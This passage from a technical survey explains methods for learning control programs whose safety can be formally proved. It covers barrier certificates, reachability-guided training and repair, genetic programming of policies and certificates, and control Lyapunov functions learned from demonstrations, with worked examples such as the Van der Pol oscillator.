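| (−2.5, 2) | −62 | 105 |
| (2.5, −2) | 561 | −105 |
| (2.5, 2) | 1,678 | −7 |

The region of E₁ contains the two corners on the left and the region of E₂ the two on the right. Together they contain the whole box, so the loop ended with two branches. (The coefficients are rounded to one decimal place, which would hide a very small y⁴ term. As printed, E₁ is also negative at some remote states, such as x = 0, y = −40. The invariant is the region around the origin.)

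The oscillator program in the first section uses the two certificates as its if-conditions. It applies P₁ wherever E₁ ≤ 0, and P₂ where E₂ ≤ 0 but E₁ > 0.

In a run from the counterexample, E₁ is positive at the start, so the program uses P₂, and its first action is −2.70. After one step of 0.01 seconds, the state is about (2.269, 1.825), and E₂ has fallen from −164 to −181. The oscillator's x rises to about 2.4 before falling. After a little under 0.4 seconds, with x near 2.1 and y near −2, E₁ drops below 0 and the program switches to P₁.

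The counterexample does not mean that P₁ is dangerous at that state. Under P₁ the oscillator behaves like a damped spring, and in continuous time the energy-like quantity

*H = y²/2 + 0.305x² + x⁴/4*

changes at the rate −2.01y², so it never rises. At the counterexample H is about 9.94. For H to stay at or below that value, |y| can never exceed 4.46 and |x| can never exceed 2.4, and both are well inside the limit of 5. P₁ is therefore safe from this state too, and H − 9.94 is a certificate of degree four that proves it. The certificate that the solver happened to find, E₁, just doesn't reach that far. A counterexample in this algorithm is a gap in the proof, which may or may not correspond to a failure of the policy.

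### Why the combined region is invariant

Switching between policies could in principle undo the proofs, since the verifier checked each policy on its own. Zhu and colleagues prove that this cannot happen here. Let U be the set of states where E₁ ≤ 0 or E₂ ≤ 0. It is an inductive invariant of the combined program for these reasons:

- U contains every initial state, because the outer loop does not end until it does.
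- U contains no unsafe state, because E₁ and E₂ are both positive on the unsafe set.
- The program never leaves U. If E₁ ≤ 0 at the current state, the program uses P₁, and E₁ cannot rise under P₁, so E₁ ≤ 0 at the next state as well. If E₁ > 0 but E₂ ≤ 0, the program uses P₂, and E₂ ≤ 0 at the next state for the same reason.

The last point relies on the inductive form of the certificates. The condition that E₁ never rises holds throughout the region of E₁, however the system got there. This matters because a run that begins under P₂ may enter that region at a state that no run of P₁ from its own initial region would visit. A proof about only those runs of P₁ would not apply to this state.

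The order of the branches also limits how often the program can switch policies. Once E₁ ≤ 0, the program uses P₁ for the rest of the run, so the oscillator program switches at most once. A program with n branches switches at most n − 1 times, because it can only move to a branch higher up the list and so cannot switch back and forth at a boundary.

The same argument works for any number of branches. Zhu and colleagues also give a pendulum program with three branches, each with its own linear rule.

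### Why imitate a network at all?

Imitating a trained neural network can produce a short program when training the program directly fails. Zhu and colleagues found this with a pendulum whose controller could only push with a force between −1 and 1, as it might have to in a low-power device. They trained a linear policy directly, both by reinforcement learning and by random search on the reward. Neither method produced a safe policy, despite much tuning of the learning rates and rewards. A neural network trained successfully on the same task, and by imitating it they quickly found a linear program that met the restriction.

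A suitable linear program therefore existed, but the direct methods failed to find it, plausibly because imitation is an easier learning problem. The oracle gives the program a target action at every state, while a reward is a single number for a long trajectory and does not show which action was at fault. Verma and colleagues make the same argument, and report that searching directly for programs with high reward performed poorly in their racing task. Bastani and colleagues used the task of balancing a pole on a cart to compare VIPER with an earlier method that trains decision trees without imitating an oracle. The earlier method had reached a reward of 104 after 200,000 practice runs, whereas VIPER reached the maximum of 200 with far fewer, even counting the runs that trained its oracle.

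These comparisons cover particular training methods on a few tasks, and better methods could change the result. *He Zhu's Research Statement* describes a later algorithm, π-PRL, that learns a program's structure and constants together by reinforcement learning. It replaces each discrete choice between program structures with adjustable weights, so that gradient-based training can work on programs too.

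A program that imitates an oracle can also inherit its limitations. When Bastani and colleagues tried to prove that their pole-balancing tree was stable, they found that neither the tree nor the network it imitated was. Both had a perfect reward, but the reward only required the pole to stay up, not to settle. They had to switch to a different oracle, a classical controller designed for stability. They then used sum-of-squares programming to prove that the resulting three-node tree is stable when every state variable starts within 0.03 of the target.

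The oracle doesn't have to satisfy the safety requirement perfectly. Zhu and colleagues consider reusing a pendulum network in a device like a Segway, where the permitted swing is much smaller than in training. Retraining the network for the new limits could take a lot of work, so they keep it as the oracle, enlarge the unsafe set, and synthesize a new program. The penalty term and the verifier enforce the new limits, while the network still provides a rough guide to balancing.

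The proof applies only to the program, not the network. A user can deploy the program alone, or run the network with a shield, a runtime monitor that substitutes the program's action whenever the network's action would take the system outside the invariant.

### What the proof assumes

The verifier needs equations that describe the system's dynamics. Zhu and colleagues note that existing algorithms can infer unknown dynamics from experiments, but the proof then applies to the inferred model.

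The equations also have to be polynomials, so a Taylor approximation replaces sin η in the pendulum's equations, where η is the pendulum's angle in radians. Cutting the series after its cubic term, for example, gives η − η³/6. This is accurate to about one part in 8,000 at 20 degrees, but at 90 degrees, the limit of the safe range, it gives 0.925 instead of 1.

Time moves in steps of 0.01 seconds, and the Euler formula computes the next state as if the rate of change were constant during each step. In the oscillator run above, the formula gives x = 2.2690 after one step, while the true value is about 2.2681. This small error recurs at every step, and the proof doesn't account for it by itself. Zhu and colleagues mention Runge–Kutta methods, which evaluate the dynamics several times per step, as a more accurate alternative, but these methods make this kind of proof require much more computation.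 Even a two-stage Runge–Kutta step applies the oscillator's cubic dynamics to a result that is already cubic, so the next state is a polynomial of degree nine instead of three. With a certificate of degree four, the third condition then has degree up to 36 instead of 12, and its sum-of-squares matrix grows from 28 rows to 190.

The bounded disturbance described in the first section can account for some of these errors. If its bounds are wide enough to include the errors from the Taylor and Euler approximations, the proof also covers the more accurate model. Wider bounds make a certificate harder to find, because the policy has to counteract a larger worst-case disturbance.

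Zhu and colleagues assume that fitting a normal distribution to the disturbances at runtime can give tight bounds on them. But a normal distribution is unbounded, so bounds estimated this way will hold with high probability at best. The proof about the model is not statistical, but it therefore gives only a statistical guarantee for the physical system.

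## What can be learned from a failed proof when no real failure is found?

When Zhu and colleagues cannot prove a linear policy safe, their algorithm halves the region of initial states and trains again. The algorithm uses only the fact that the proof failed. Reachability analysis provides more information. It encloses all possible trajectories in a sequence of sets, which show where the proof failed and by how much, and this is useful even when the policy is safe.

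In the earlier example, where an action u moves the state x to 1.2x + u, the policy u = −0.2x is safe because it keeps x constant. Suppose the verifier again splits the initial set into ten intervals and bounds the terms 1.2x and −0.2x separately. For x between 2.4 and 3, the terms are at most 3.6 and −0.48, so the verifier can only guarantee that the next state is at most 3.12, and it rejects the policy because this is above the limit of 3. If it returns x = 3 as a counterexample, this doesn't help the learner, because the policy is already safe there.

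The excess of 0.12 does help the learner. For a general policy u = −kx, the verifier's bound is 3.6 − 2.4k, which falls as k grows and reaches 3 at k = 0.25, so reducing the excess leads the learner to a policy that this verifier can prove.

### Three causes of a failed proof

Wang and Zhu (2023), in *Verification-guided Programmatic Controller Synthesis*, suggest that a proof can fail for three reasons:

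- The policy really does reach an unsafe state or miss its goal.
- Approximation errors put states into the verifier's sets that no trajectory visits.
- A trajectory breaks a requirement between two control steps. Reinforcement learning samples the state only at the start and end of each step, whereas a sound verifier has to cover the time in between.

Wang and Zhu argue that a loop that learns from individual failing trajectories may work poorly, because approximation errors and the states between steps are not observable during training. This is plausible, but their experiments don't include such a loop. Their own method, VEL (verification-based learning), trains on the sets computed by the verifier.

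### The program and its task

The running example is the Van der Pol oscillator, with dx₁/dt = x₂ and dx₂/dt = (1 − x₁²)x₂ − x₁ + u. It starts with x₁ between −0.51 and −0.49 and x₂ between 0.49 and 0.51. After 120 steps of 0.05 seconds, both variables must lie between −0.05 and 0.05. On the way, the oscillator must avoid the box where x₁ is between −0.3 and −0.25 and x₂ is between 0.2 and 0.35.

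The programs have linear conditions and linear actions:

```
E  ::=  C | if B then C else E
B  ::=  θ₁ + θ₂·x ≥ 0
C  ::=  θ₃ + θ₄·x | constant
```

Here x is the list of state variables, and each θ stands for constants that the search has to find. VEL does not start from random constants. It takes an initial program from the oracle-free algorithm that Qiu and Zhu introduced in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning without Oracles* (2022). For the oscillator, this gave:

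```
if 28.33x₁ + 4.23x₂ + 4.16 ≥ 0:   return 6.79x₁ − 8.56x₂ + 0.35
else:                             return 11.01x₁ − 13.50x₂ + 8.71
```

According to Wang and Zhu, the else-branch first steers the oscillator away from the unsafe box, and the other branch then takes it to the target. (With these exact coefficients the oscillator would drift away from the target, so the printed program has probably lost a sign or a scaling factor. Its form is unaffected.)

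The program succeeded in extensive simulations, but the proof failed. The verifier's sets kept growing, and the last one was too large to fit inside the target.

### Training on the verifier's sets

VEL uses Flow\*, a reachability tool that represents sets by Taylor models, which are polynomials with an added error interval. It computes what Wang and Zhu call a symbolic rollout, a simulated run made of sets instead of single states. Each control step takes three calculations:

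1. Flow\* encloses all the states in which the system could be at the start of the step.
2. Taylor model arithmetic encloses all the actions that the program could return in those states.
3. Flow\* encloses every state that the system could pass through during the next 0.05 seconds while any of those actions is held constant.

A loss then measures how badly the rollout violates the specification. For a single state and a requirement such as x₁ ≤ 0.05, the loss is the amount by which x₁ exceeds 0.05, or 0 if it doesn't. The loss for several requirements is the largest of their individual losses if all of them must hold, and the smallest if any one is enough.

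VEL computes the loss of a set by enclosing it in a box and taking the worst case over the box. Suppose the final box has x₁ between −0.03 and 0.08 and x₂ well within the target range. Its loss is 0.03, even if every real trajectory ends inside the target. Now suppose an earlier box, with x₁ between −0.29 and −0.27 and x₂ between 0.33 and 0.40, overlaps the unsafe box. To clear the unsafe box, it would have to move 0.03 left, 0.04 right, 0.20 down or 0.02 up, so its loss is 0.02, the smallest of these distances. The loss of the whole rollout is the largest loss at any step, counting the target requirement only at the last step.

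Wang and Zhu prove that a policy meets the specification if this loss L is zero, because the boxes contain every reachable state. A correct policy can still have a positive loss, so VEL treats real failures and approximation errors alike and changes the constants until neither remains.

Flow\* does not provide derivatives of the loss, so VEL estimates them with a random search like the one Zhu and colleagues used for imitation. Unlike that search, VEL averages over several random directions before each update, and it moves the constants to lower a loss instead of to raise a score. In the one-constant example, suppose L is the excess over 3 and k starts at 0.2, with the trial step and learning rate both set to 0.01. The trial losses are 0.096 at k = 0.21 and 0.144 at k = 0.19, so k moves to 0.248. A second update moves it to about 0.277, where the loss is zero and the proof succeeds.

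The verifier's quality affects the search as well as the final check. If the verifier in this example didn't split the initial set, its bound would be 3.6 + 3k for positive k. This bound rises with k, so reducing the loss would push k towards 0, where the policy does nothing, and the search would fail.

### Results and the scope of the proofs

Wang and Zhu tested VEL on 14 benchmarks, including cruise control, a quadrotor and a cart with a pole, and obtained a verified program for each. Seven of the initial programs passed verification immediately. The other seven performed well in tests but failed verification, which Wang and Zhu attribute to approximation errors. These seven needed the training loop, and their total times ranged from 2 seconds for a small three-variable system to 196 seconds for cruise control.

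The loop is practical only if each check is quick, since every update requires two reachability computations per random direction. On a benchmark with a cart attached to a spring, verifying the final program took 0.86 seconds, but the whole process took 151 seconds, about 175 times as long. Wang and Zhu note that the loss could also stop falling before it reaches zero, though this did not happen on their benchmarks.

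VEL trains and verifies a smooth version of each program, so the proofs do not apply to the program exactly as written. An if-then-else makes the action jump at the boundary between branches, which gradient-based training cannot handle well. Qiu and Zhu therefore replaced it with a weighted average of the two branches. The weight of the then-branch is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is the value of the expression in the condition.

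Near the boundary between the branches, the smooth version can return a very different value from the program as written. At x₁ = −0.2 and x₂ = 0.35, z is about −0.03, so the oscillator program as written uses the else-branch and returns 1.78. The smooth version gives the two branches almost equal weight and returns −1.07. For a fixed x₂, x₁ has to change by about 0.14 for the then-branch's weight to rise from 12% to 88%, so the blending covers a wider range than the unsafe box, which is only 0.05 wide. An engineer who wants to rely on the proof has to deploy the smooth version, or verify the program with sharp branches separately.

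Eleven of the 14 specifications cover only a finite number of steps. For the pendulum, the oscillator and the cart on a spring, Wang and Zhu extend the proof to unlimited time. They show, for example, that if the pendulum starts with its angle and angular velocity both between −0.1 and 0.1, it stays safe throughout the run and ends back in that range. The same argument then applies to every later run. Unlike an inductive invariant, the starting region only has to contain the system at the end of each run, not at every step.

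### Other ways to score a reachable set

*Verification in the Loop* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) is an earlier method that resembles VEL's but is for linear and neural policies. It also runs a reachability tool during training and estimates gradients by perturbing the policy's parameters. The tool returns a reachable set, which the method scores in one of two ways. The geometric score uses the size of the set's overlap with the unsafe or goal region, or the squared distance between them if they don't overlap. The other score treats each region as a uniform distribution and uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much work it would take to move one distribution onto another.

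On a cruise-control task, the new method took about 60 updates to find a linear policy that could be proved correct. DDPG, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, needed about 13,600 iterations. DDPG's policy was safe in 99.8% of simulated runs, but the verifier could not determine whether it was correct. These counts understate the new method's computation, because each of its updates includes reachability computations. Training a neural policy for the Van der Pol oscillator took about 55 updates of about 86 seconds each, or nearly 80 minutes in total. With a tighter verifier, training took only 40 updates, but each lasted 115 seconds, so the total time hardly changed.

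A reachable set that overlaps the goal does not prove that every trajectory reaches it. Wang and colleagues therefore finish by splitting the initial set and keeping the parts from which the verifier can prove success. For the oscillator, this kept 60% of the initial set with the geometric score and all of it with the Wasserstein score. VEL avoids this step by requiring the entire final set to lie inside the goal.

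Wang and colleagues also describe a case in which the failed proof gave no useful information. When they trained a neural policy for cruise control over 75 steps, the approximation errors became so large that perturbing the parameters might not change the reachable set. They got around this by using a neural policy for the first 6 steps, to avoid a collision, and a linear one for the next 50, to reach the goal.

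*Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett, 2025) replaces random perturbations with exact gradients. The verifier, CROWN, bounds each operation in the policy and the dynamics by linear functions. These bounds are differentiable, so ordinary gradient descent can train the policy on them. On the Van der Pol task, training took 45 seconds, compared with 188 seconds for the paper's replication of the 2021 method. That replication was far faster than the original, so the ratio depends on the implementation.

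A loss term can penalize the volume of the verifier's boxes. In an experiment with a unicycle model, one policy was trained with a large weight on this term and another with a small weight. The two behaved almost identically in simulation, but the verifier's boxes were much tighter for the policy with the larger weight, which made it easier to verify.

Another of their experiments shows that a simpler policy isn't always easier to verify. They trained a linear policy and a neural network with three hidden layers to steer the unicycle past two obstacles. Simulated trajectories under the linear policy avoided both obstacles, but the verifier's boxes hit one, so the proof failed. With the neural network, the boxes avoided both, which proved that the unicycle would too.

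Very loose sets cause trouble here too. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, penalize the growth of reachable sets and report that the sets can be so large early in training that the loss becomes unstable. To prevent this, they use a curriculum that begins with easier problems. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) recommends training on the verifier's bounds and suggests adding a loss on concrete counterexamples as a further guard.

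### Repairing only the states where the proof fails

Changing a program's constants affects its actions in many states at once, so fixing one part of the proof may break another. ReachECO, the method introduced in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026), instead changes the action only in selected parts of the state space. It works on policies that divide that space into finitely many boxes, or cells, and assign one fixed action to each. Such a policy amounts to a long list of if-then rules, although in the paper's experiments it comes from a trained network that compiles into a digital circuit.

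The verifier returns the boxes of states from which the policy's next action might lead to a violation. ReachECO looks for other actions that would keep the system safe from those states. If none exists, as when a car is already too close to an obstacle to stop, the method goes back one step and looks for an earlier change that leaves a safe way forward. Each success gives a constraint on the actions in certain cells. A solver then picks one action per cell that satisfies all the constraints, preferring small changes, and the verifier checks the repaired policy. Bastani and colleagues made a similar repair by hand when they added a test to their Pong tree.

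In a car-navigation task, the original policy had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, but the verifier found a possible collision after three steps. ReachECO produced a provable policy in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells, some of which the simulated runs hardly ever visited. Kresse and colleagues say the changes to these rarely visited cells may have fixed rare failures that the simulations missed, or may only have compensated for approximation errors; the proof holds in either case.

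On a cruise-control task, Kresse and colleagues trained five policies. ReachECO repaired all five and proved them safe for unlimited time, and the mean reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. Kresse and colleagues also tried training the policies further with STLGym, which learns from simulated trajectories. None of the retrained policies was safe in every test run, so none could be proved safe.

Repairs can be small even when a policy fails often. In a spacecraft-docking task, one policy was safe in only 75.9% of simulated runs from the initial region. ReachECO changed 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total, and completed the repair and proof in 1.1 hours. Repair time depends heavily on how many steps back the method has to search. On a smaller version of the cruise-control task, the average time fell from 163 to 29 seconds when the method stored states from which it had already shown that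 failure was unavoidable.

### Learning new conditions from failed runs

The methods so far adjust a policy's numbers or actions. A failure can also show that the program lacks a condition it needs. *Program Synthesis using Abstraction Refinement* (2017) applies this idea to programs that transform strings and matrices. It searches for a program using a coarse description of what each operation does, and refines that description whenever the resulting program fails on the given examples.

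*Abstraction Refinement-Guided Program Synthesis for Robot Learning from Demonstrations* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to robot arms. Its system, RoboScribe, begins with a program with a single step, "reach the goal", and trains a neural network to carry it out. If this fails, RoboScribe learns a condition that separates the states in the failed runs from the states just before success in human demonstrations. For a robot that must pick up and place a block, the condition might be that the gripper is within a certain distance of the block. Meeting this condition becomes a new intermediate step in the program, with its own neural network.

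RoboScribe's refinement loop uses no formal verifier. It refines programs using failed runs, so every failure is real, but success can only be estimated from further runs. On seven tasks, the average number of refinements needed ranged from 2.2 to 5.6. RoboScribe can also learn programs with loops, which can handle more objects than they were trained on, though not reliably. A program trained to stack four blocks succeeded in 55% of trials with five blocks and 15% with six.

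## Can the policy and its certificate be searched for together?

Most of the methods in the previous section change the policy when a proof fails, but they compute reachable sets instead of certificates. Zhu and colleagues use certificates, but they look for one only after choosing the program, so the search can settle on a safe policy that has no certificate of the chosen kind.

Fixing the policy before searching for a certificate can make the search fail even when the policy is safe. In the toy system from the first section, an action a moves the state s to s + a. The policy a = s³ − s is safe, but no polynomial of any degree proves this in the non-increasing form. The polynomial would have to be at most 0 between −1 and 1 and positive at distance 2 or more from zero, so it would grow without limit in both directions and increase when the policy moves a large s to s³. The policy a = −s/2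 is also safe, and s² − 1 is a certificate for it. A search that can still change the policy may find this policy and its certificate.

### Why the joint search is harder

Suppose a point (x, y) moves in the plane according to dx/dt = uy and dy/dt = −y − ux. Friction reduces y but not x, and the action u, between −1 and 1, spins the point around the origin. The policy has to bring the point to the origin. Its sketch is "return k", which spins the point at a constant rate. The certificate is a Lyapunov function V = x² + cxy + y², which is positive away from the origin for any c between −2 and 2. Under the policy, V changes at the rate

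*−ck·x² − c·xy + (ck − 2)·y²*

and this has to be negative everywhere except at the origin.

Finding one constant is easy if the other is known. With k = 1, every c between 0 and 1.6 works, and with c = 1, every k from about 0.14 to 1 works. When both are unknown, the rate contains their product, ck, and the solutions no longer form a convex set. For example, spinning clockwise (k = 1, c = 1) and counterclockwise (k = −1, c = −1) both work. Halfway between these solutions, k and c are both 0, so the point doesn't spin and x never shrinks.

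Conditions like this one, which are linear in each group of unknowns but contain products of the two, are called bilinear. A common approach is to alternate between improving the policy with the certificate fixed and improving the certificate with the policy fixed. This can get stuck. At k = 0 and c = 0, changing k alone does not make V fall where y = 0, and changing c alone makes V rise at some states, so progress requires changing both at once.

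Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan (2018), in *Learning Control Lyapunov Functions from Counterexamples and Demonstrations*, tried alternation on eight control problems, starting from a policy designed for a linear approximation of the system. Two systems had no such policy to start from, numerical errors stopped the search on two more, and on another the search ended without a solution.

Gradient descent can train a neural policy and a neural certificate together. Two other methods express both as formulas. One evolves the policy and the certificate together, and the other searches only for a certificate and derives the policy from it.

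### Evolving both as formulas

Verdier and Mazo use genetic programming, which keeps a population of candidate formulas and repeatedly recombines and mutates the better ones. The user supplies a grammar instead of a fixed template. For polynomials it looks like this:

```
pol    ::=  const × mon | pol + pol
mon    ::=  var | var × mon
var    ::=  s₁ | ... | sₙ
const  ::=  a random number between −10 and 10
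```

Because a polynomial can be a sum of two polynomials, the formula can have any number of terms. The algorithm stores each formula as an expression tree, with an operator such as + at the top and its arguments below. A candidate is a pair of trees, one for the certificate and one for the policy. The search then runs as follows:

1. Generate a random population that fits the grammar.
2. Tune the constants in each candidate to improve its score on a finite sample of states.
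3. Pass every candidate that meets all the conditions at every sampled state to the solver dReal. If dReal finds a violation, add the counterexample to the sample.
4. Copy the best candidates into a new population and fill the remaining places by crossover and mutation. Then return to step 2.

Crossover swaps parts of two trees, and mutation replaces part of a tree with a newly generated part. Both replace a part only with another of the same grammatical type, such as a monomial with a monomial, so the results still fit the grammar. The search ends when dReal proves every condition for some candidate, or after a maximum number of rounds, called generations.

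The score has to show which of two wrong candidates is closer to being right. At each sampled state, the error is the amount by which a condition fails, or 0 if it holds. The score for that condition is 1/(1 + e), where e is the square root of the sum of the squared errors. For example, errors of 0.3 and 0.4 at two states give e = 0.5 and a score of 0.67. A candidate gets another point for each condition dReal proves. If two candidates tie, the one with fewer constants ranks higher, which favors short formulas.

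To avoid spurious counterexamples, Verdier and Mazo also tighten the conditions on the sampled states by at least dReal's tolerance δ.

### One function for safety and arrival

The task in these experiments is to reach a goal set while staying in a safe set. Verdier and Mazo prove it with a single function V that combines the roles of a barrier certificate and a Lyapunov function. For a system that moves continuously, the conditions are:

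1. V ≤ 0 at every initial state.
2. V > 0 on the boundary of the safe set.
3. At every safe state outside the goal where V ≤ 0, V falls at a rate of at least γ, a fixed positive number.

V is at most 0 at the start and falls at a rate of at least γ per second until the system reaches the goal, so the system can't reach the boundary of the safe set, where V is positive. Because V is continuous and the safe set is closed and bounded, V has a lowest value there. If that value is −m, the system must reach the goal within m/γ seconds.

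These conditions do not keep the system in the goal once it arrives, so Verdier and Mazo add a level β. V must be above β on the goal's boundary and must keep falling inside the goal until it reaches β. They also give conditions for systems whose state can jump, such as those whose policy measures the state only at intervals.

Only the third condition involves the policy, so the score applies the conditions in order. V's rate of change counts only once V has the right sign at the sampled initial and boundary states.

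### What evolution found

One test system has three state variables and two actions, with ds₁/dt = u₁, ds₂/dt = u₂ and ds₃/dt = s₁u₂ − s₂u₁. A change of variables turns the equations of a unicycle into this form. No continuous policy can make this system settle at the origin from all nearby states, but the task only requires it to come within 0.5 of zero in each variable. The system starts with s₁ and s₂ between −3 and 3 and s₃ between −0.1 and 0.1, and every variable must stay between −5 and 5.

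Verdier and Mazo fixed the form of the certificate, a constant plus a multiple of each squared variable. The grammar for the policy allowed linear formulas, polynomials, and formulas that jump when s₃ changes sign. Seven of ten runs found a solution within 200 generations, taking about 20 minutes on average. Six of the seven policies contained jumps. The other was a polynomial (rounded here):

*u₁ = −0.52s₁ + 1.47s₂s₃*
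*u₂ = −0.17s₂ − 5.77s₁s₃ + 1.17s₃²*
*V = 0.3457s₁² + 0.2184s₂² + 21.69s₃² − 5.375*

The policy clips both actions to between −1 and 1. When it clips neither, the terms s₂s₃ and s₁s₃ add −5.77s₁²s₃ − 1.47s₂²s₃ to the rate of change of s₃, which pushes s₃ towards zero. The certificate meets the task's requirements by a small margin, since V is about −0.08 at the outermost initial states and its minimum on the safe boundary is about 0.08.

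The runs found only complicated policies, but a linear one is enough for this task. With u₁ = −0.2s₁ and u₂ = −0.2s₂, the products s₁u₂ and s₂u₁ are equal, so s₃ stays constant while s₁ and s₂ shrink. The function s₁² + s₂² + 81s₃² − 20 meets all three conditions for this policy and has the form that Verdier and Mazo prescribed. The search may have missed this policy because the proof works only if the policy's two constants agree to within about 5%.

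Their other example is a boost converter, a circuit that raises a voltage by switching between two modes. The initial and goal sets are close to the edge of the safe set, so a quadratic certificate was unlikely to work. Verdier and Mazo therefore wrote a term that rises steeply near the edges, and let the algorithm evolve a polynomial to add to it. Three of ten runs succeeded, after 104 to 151 generations, or roughly 35 to 50 minutes. One of the resulting certificates has nine polynomial terms besides the constant and the edge term. In each state, the policy picks the mode in which the certificate V falls faster, so it did not have to evolve separately.

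In both examples, the user fixed the form of either the certificate or the policy. *Formal Synthesis of Analytic Controllers for Sampled-Data Systems via Genetic Programming* (Verdier and Mazo, 2018) had earlier left both forms partly open for a pendulum mounted on a cart. The certificate could have any number of terms up to degree two, and the policy could switch between up to three linear rules. Ten runs averaged 268 seconds each. One solution used a single rule, −11.1 times the angle minus 13.3 times the angular velocity, clipped to between −6 and 6.

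### Timed tasks without a certificate

Some tasks have deadlines. For example, a vehicle may have to reach a charging station within ten seconds and stay out of a corridor until then. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for such requirements. In *Formal synthesis of closed-form sampled-data controllers for nonlinear continuous-time systems*, Verdier, Kochdumper and colleagues evolve policies for tasks written in this language without using a certificate.

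Genetic programming scores each policy on simulated trajectories, which are fast enough to compute for many candidates. Reachability analysis is slower, so it checks only the best one. If the check fails, the algorithm extracts an initial state and a sequence of disturbances under which the policy violates the requirement, and adds them to the simulations. The resulting policy is a formula that may depend on time as well as the state.

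Reachable sets show which states are possible at each moment, but not which trajectory leads to which state. Verdier and colleagues therefore replace each requirement on trajectories with a stricter one on sets. If the sets meet the stricter requirement, every trajectory meets the original one, but a correct policy may still fail the check. The proofs cover only a finite period.

### Reading the policy off a control Lyapunov function

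In the boost converter, the certificate determines the policy. A control Lyapunov function does the same for stability. It is 0 at the target state and positive elsewhere, and at every other state at least one allowed action decreases it. An ordinary Lyapunov function, by contrast, has to decrease under one particular policy.

In the spinning-point example, V changes under an action u at the rate

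*−c·xy − 2y² + c·u·(y² − x²).*

With c = 1, some action makes V fall at every state except the origin. Choosing the action that makes V fall fastest gives a program with two branches:

```
if y² − x² ≤ 0:   return 1
else:             return −1
```

A formula by the mathematician Eduardo Sontag gives another policy. It applies when the action enters the equations linearly, so that the rate of V is a + bu, where a and b depend only on the state. With a single action of unlimited size, the policy is

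*u = −(a + √(a² + b⁴)) / b,*

or 0 where b = 0. Substituting this into a + bu gives −√(a² + b⁴), which is negative at every state except the target. Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan point to variants for actions of limited size. The search is then for V alone.

If the action u is left open, a counterexample can give the learner two ways to correct V. Suppose the learner tries c = 0 and the verifier returns the state (1, 0). V changes at the rate −cu there, so it stays constant whatever the action. To make V decrease, the learner needs either c > 0 with a positive action or c < 0 with a negative one. Every such counterexample adds another choice, and a learner that has to consider the combinations faces an NP-hard problem.

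### Letting a demonstrator choose the action

Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan add a third component to the loop, a demonstrator that returns an action for any state. When the verifier finds a counterexample, the learner requires V to decrease under the demonstrator's action at that state. If the demonstrator spins the point clockwise, with u = 1 at (1, 0), the choice reduces to the condition c > 0. The learner might then try c = 1, halfway between 0 and 2, which the verifier accepts.

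The same thing happens in larger problems, where V is a sum of fixed terms with unknown coefficients, such as c₁x² + c₂xy + c₃y². Once the demonstrator has chosen the action, each counterexample adds linear inequalities on these coefficients, as in the search by Ahmed and colleagues in the second section. The demonstrator's action rules out some valid functions, such as the one with c = −1, but it removes the either-or choices.

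Bad demonstrations can leave the learner without a candidate, but the proof does not depend on them, because the verifier checks only V, the candidate control Lyapunov function. In the experiments, the demonstrator is a model-predictive controller, which plans a series of actions by numerical optimization, carries out only the first, and then plans again. Replanning takes a lot of computation while the system is running, and the controller comes without a proof. The policy derived from the control Lyapunov function replaces this controller and takes little computation.

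The verifier uses a semidefinite program closely related to sum-of-squares programming. A failed sum-of-squares search doesn't return a violating state, as the second section explained, but this version returns values for the monomials. These values may be inconsistent, such as x = 1 and x² = 2, which no real state satisfies. The learner can still use them because V is linear in its monomials. It queries the demonstrator at the state given by the first-degree values.

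Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan looked for quadratic functions on eight problems. These are the fastest successful runs:

| System | State variables | Demonstrations | Iterations | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, first part of a path | 3 | 23 | 71 | 12 |
| Unicycle, second part | 3 | 2 | 57 | 4 |
| Cart on a spring with a rotating arm | 4 | 19 | 76 | 8 |
| Pendulum on a cart | 4 | 34 | 50 | 19 |
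| Wheeled robot | 4 | 7 | 25 | 1 |
| Two wheeled robots | 8 | 30 | 81 | 46 |
| Fan-driven aircraft, forward flight | 4 | 4 | 64 | 10 |
| Fan-driven aircraft, hovering | 6 | 57 | 124 | 47 |

The learner uses fewer demonstrations than iterations because it doesn't need one when V itself has the wrong sign. On every problem, the search failed with the coarsest version of the verifier and succeeded after the researchers made the verifier more precise.

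An earlier version of the loop, which had no demonstrator, timed out after two hours on every problem. Using demonstrations at random states instead of at counterexamples also worked poorly. That approach succeeded in every run only on the single wheeled robot, where it needed at least 55 demonstrations instead of 7, and it never succeeded on two robots or on either aircraft task.

The aircraft oscillates more when hovering under its new policy than under the planner it replaces. In one simulation, the wheeled robot left the safe set under the planner but not under the new policy, although the starting state was outside the region that the proof covers.

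### Fitting an explicit policy to demonstrations

*Formal Policy Learning from Demonstrations for Reachability Properties* (Ravanbakhsh, Sankaranarayanan and Seshia, 2019) uses a similar loop to find the policy itself. The policy is a weighted sum of terms the user chooses, such as state variables, their products or their sines.

A simple policy usually cannot copy the planner's actions exactly, so the demonstrator returns a range of acceptable actions instead. The planner's estimated remaining cost serves as a Lyapunov function. An action is acceptable if it makes this cost fall at least λ times as fast as the planner's action does, where λ is between 0 and 1.

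Suppose the remaining cost in the spinning-point example is x² + xy + y². The planner's best actions are 1 at the state (1, 0) and −1 at (0, 1). A constant policy can't match both, and a least-squares fit averages them to 0, which is the only constant that fails the task. With λ = 0.1, the acceptable actions at (1, 0) range from 0.1 to 1, and every action is acceptable at (0, 1). Any constant from 0.1 to 1 lies in both ranges and solves the task.

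When a candidate policy fails, the algorithm follows the failed trajectory until it finds a state where the policy's action is outside the acceptable range. The range at that state gives new linear constraints on the policy's weights.

For a car following a road, the method used 16 demonstrations to find a policy that is a linear function of the state variables plus a constant. For a model of the fan-driven aircraft, it needed 46 demonstrations and terms that included the sine and cosine of an angle. Without those two terms, the search stopped after 20 iterations with no solution. Ordinary regression on the planner's actions failed on both systems with every amount of training data Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried.

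These policies have not been proved correct, however. Instead of a verifier, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues use a million random simulations and a targeted search for failures, and they call a policy that passes "likely correct". A verifier could replace these tests in the loop, but their results do not show whether it would confirm these policies.

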